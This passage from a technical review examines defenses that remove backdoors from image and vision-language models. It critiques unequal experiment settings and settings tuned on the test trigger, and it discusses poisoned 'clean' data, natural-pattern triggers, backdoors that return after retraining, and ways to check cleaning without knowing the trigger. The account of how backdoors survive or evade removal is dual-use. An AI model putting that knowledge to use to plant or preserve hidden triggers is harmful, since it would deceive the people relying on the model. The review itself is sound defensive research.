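The rerun used the same amount of data for both methods, but not the same amount of training. In batches of 64, ten passes take about 78,000 updates with 500,000 pairs but only about 3,100 with 20,000 pictures, so part of the collapse may come from stopping sooner. GARD makes equally few updates, but each one includes a search for harmful changes to the pictures. On one GPU, CleanCLIP took 215 minutes with 500,000 pairs and GARD took 42.5 minutes with 20,000 pictures. If CleanCLIP's time scales with the data, it would need about nine minutes for 20,000, so GARD used roughly five times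 as much computation. Running CleanCLIP for 50 passes instead of ten would have been a fairer test.

The choice of images probably favours GARD and InverTune as well. Every caption has the form "a photo of a ...", so there are only 1,000 different captions. CleanCLIP trains its text encoder on reworded captions, and captions this short leave little to reword. PAR pushes both encoders away from their old state and then has to rebuild the text encoder from these captions alone. The parts of GARD and InverTune that remove the backdoor work on images, and InverTune was designed for ImageNet.

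Balanced labelled data can still work for removing backdoors. Bansal and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning needed as few as 5,000 labelled ImageNet pictures. Its learning rate in the main experiment was $10^{-4}$, more than 20 times the rate for plain fine-tuning in the rerun. The loss and the learning rate therefore probably matter more than the labels, although Bansal and colleagues' models also started out much weaker.

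GARD doesn't depend on class labels either, since it also worked with 20,000 captioned web pictures in the retrieval test. Wang, Cai and colleagues did not rerun the other methods on those 20,000 pairs. Doing so would have shown how much the ImageNet captions hurt those methods' performance. The rerun is good evidence that GARD needs less data than the other methods do at their usual settings, but weaker evidence that they can't work with so little data.

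### Settings tuned on the test trigger

Results are too optimistic when researchers try many settings and keep the one with the lowest ASR, because a defender can't do this. Bansal and colleagues reported the best outcomes of their trials when they cleaned their models with pairs from MS-COCO and SBU Captions. These came from a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, 50 times their usual one, and a self-supervised weight of 8 instead of 1.

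Singh and colleagues tuned every method only on ResNet-50 with the striped patch, so their results for the other triggers and for ViT-B/32 don't have this problem.

Tuning a defense by clean accuracy alone is risky. In trials with CleanCLIP, the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy also left the most of the backdoor intact. A defender would do better to decide beforehand how much accuracy they are willing to lose, then use the strongest cleaning that stays within that limit.

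### Poison in the clean data

Supposedly clean data that still contain the trigger can undo the cleaning without any visible sign. For GARD, a single poisoned picture among 20,000 was enough to preserve part of the BadCLIP backdoor. The picture was one of only 21 with the target's label, and the model trained on it in each of ten passes. Each time, the contrastive part of GARD's loss trained the model directly to match the trigger with the target.

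PAR was less affected when Singh and colleagues left striped pictures in its clean data. The attack success rate in retrieval still fell from 98.2% to 11.4%, and the drop in classification was similar. The two teams used different triggers and encoders, so it isn't clear that PAR tolerates poisoned data better in general.

Inspecting the data by hand will find a visible patch with a wrong caption, but it will probably miss a faint overlay. Label-consistent poison has no wrong captions to find. It's safer to use pictures an attacker could not have altered, such as the defender's own photographs or newly generated images.

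### Triggers that nobody tested

A method that removes every trigger in a published table may still fail on a new kind of trigger, as CleanCLIP did when Singh and colleagues replaced random noise with stripes. Most tests also assume that clean data doesn't contain the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that responds to patterns already common in ordinary pictures. Its ASR stayed above 96% after distillation on clean data. Distillation normally removes artificial triggers because they are absent from the clean data, but these patterns are present, so the student learns the teacher's response to them. Vetting the clean data more carefully wouldn't help, because the patterns occur in it naturally.

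### Backdoors that return after further training

A cleaned model can pass all six checks and still regain its backdoor after further training. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied this in image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They cleaned backdoored models with several methods, all of which gave low ASRs, and then briefly trained the models on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor came back quickly in every case. The ASR recovered to more than 80% on average even after the two methods with the best results before this test, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning.

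Models that had never been poisoned kept a low ASR after the same training on a few triggered pictures. The cleaned models must therefore have retained something of the old backdoor, rather than just learning a new one from the pictures. Min, Qin and colleagues found that cleaning had not moved the weights far enough from the backdoored model, and a little training was enough to move them back. They could also reactivate the backdoor in cleaned models by altering only the inputs.

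Only the models trained on real triggered pictures with the correct labels kept a low attack success rate after the retraining. A defender who knows the trigger therefore has a strong reason to train on it this way instead of relying on a method designed for unknown triggers.

Zhu and colleagues later saw the backdoor return rapidly after other recent removal methods too. They proposed a method that kept the ASR low after retraining. It trains the model against changes that resemble the backdoor's features but leave the content of the picture intact. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high ASR after pruning, while the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. They did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so it's hard to say whether OrthoPurify removed the backdoor completely or only removed more of it than pruning did.

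In all these experiments, the new training data contained the trigger. There is less evidence on whether a backdoor returns when the new data is clean. *PBP* (2024), which studies malware classifiers, reports that models often drift back to backdoored behaviour when fine-tuned on clean data alone. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models that had unlearned certain texts. Fine-tuning on harmless text brought some of the content back, especially when the harmless sentences were structured like the forgotten ones. That work concerns knowledge, not backdoors, but it gives defenders good reason to repeat the checks after every later round of training.

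### Checking without the trigger

The ASR is an average over triggered inputs, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it. Guessing the trigger is hopeless because a 16-by-16-pixel patch in full colour has more than $10^{1800}$ possible patterns, and a precise backdoor won't respond to most near misses. A low success rate on guessed triggers is therefore almost no evidence that the real one fails.

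The defender can still run a trigger search on the cleaned model and on a trusted model of the same type. If one class stands out only in the cleaned model, the backdoor has probably survived. If none does, the search may have looked for the wrong kind of trigger. In Wang, Cai and colleagues' probes, for example, BadCLIP's target class ranked first with a patch trigger but 147th of 1,000 classes with a trigger that changed the whole picture. It also helps to use a different search from the one used in cleaning, because the model may have learned to resist only that search.

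Another option is to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, clean the copy with the intended method and settings, and measure the known trigger's ASR. A high ASR shows that the method is too weak for this model. A low ASR is weaker evidence, because the original backdoor may survive even when the planted one is removed. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored retriever, a model that selects documents for an AI search agent, then unlearned the second in the hope of removing both. The planted trigger's ASR rose to 100% after planting and fell back to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor remained. A defender who tested only the planted trigger would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean. Planting several triggers of different kinds, with different targets, makes this mistake less likely but can't rule it out.
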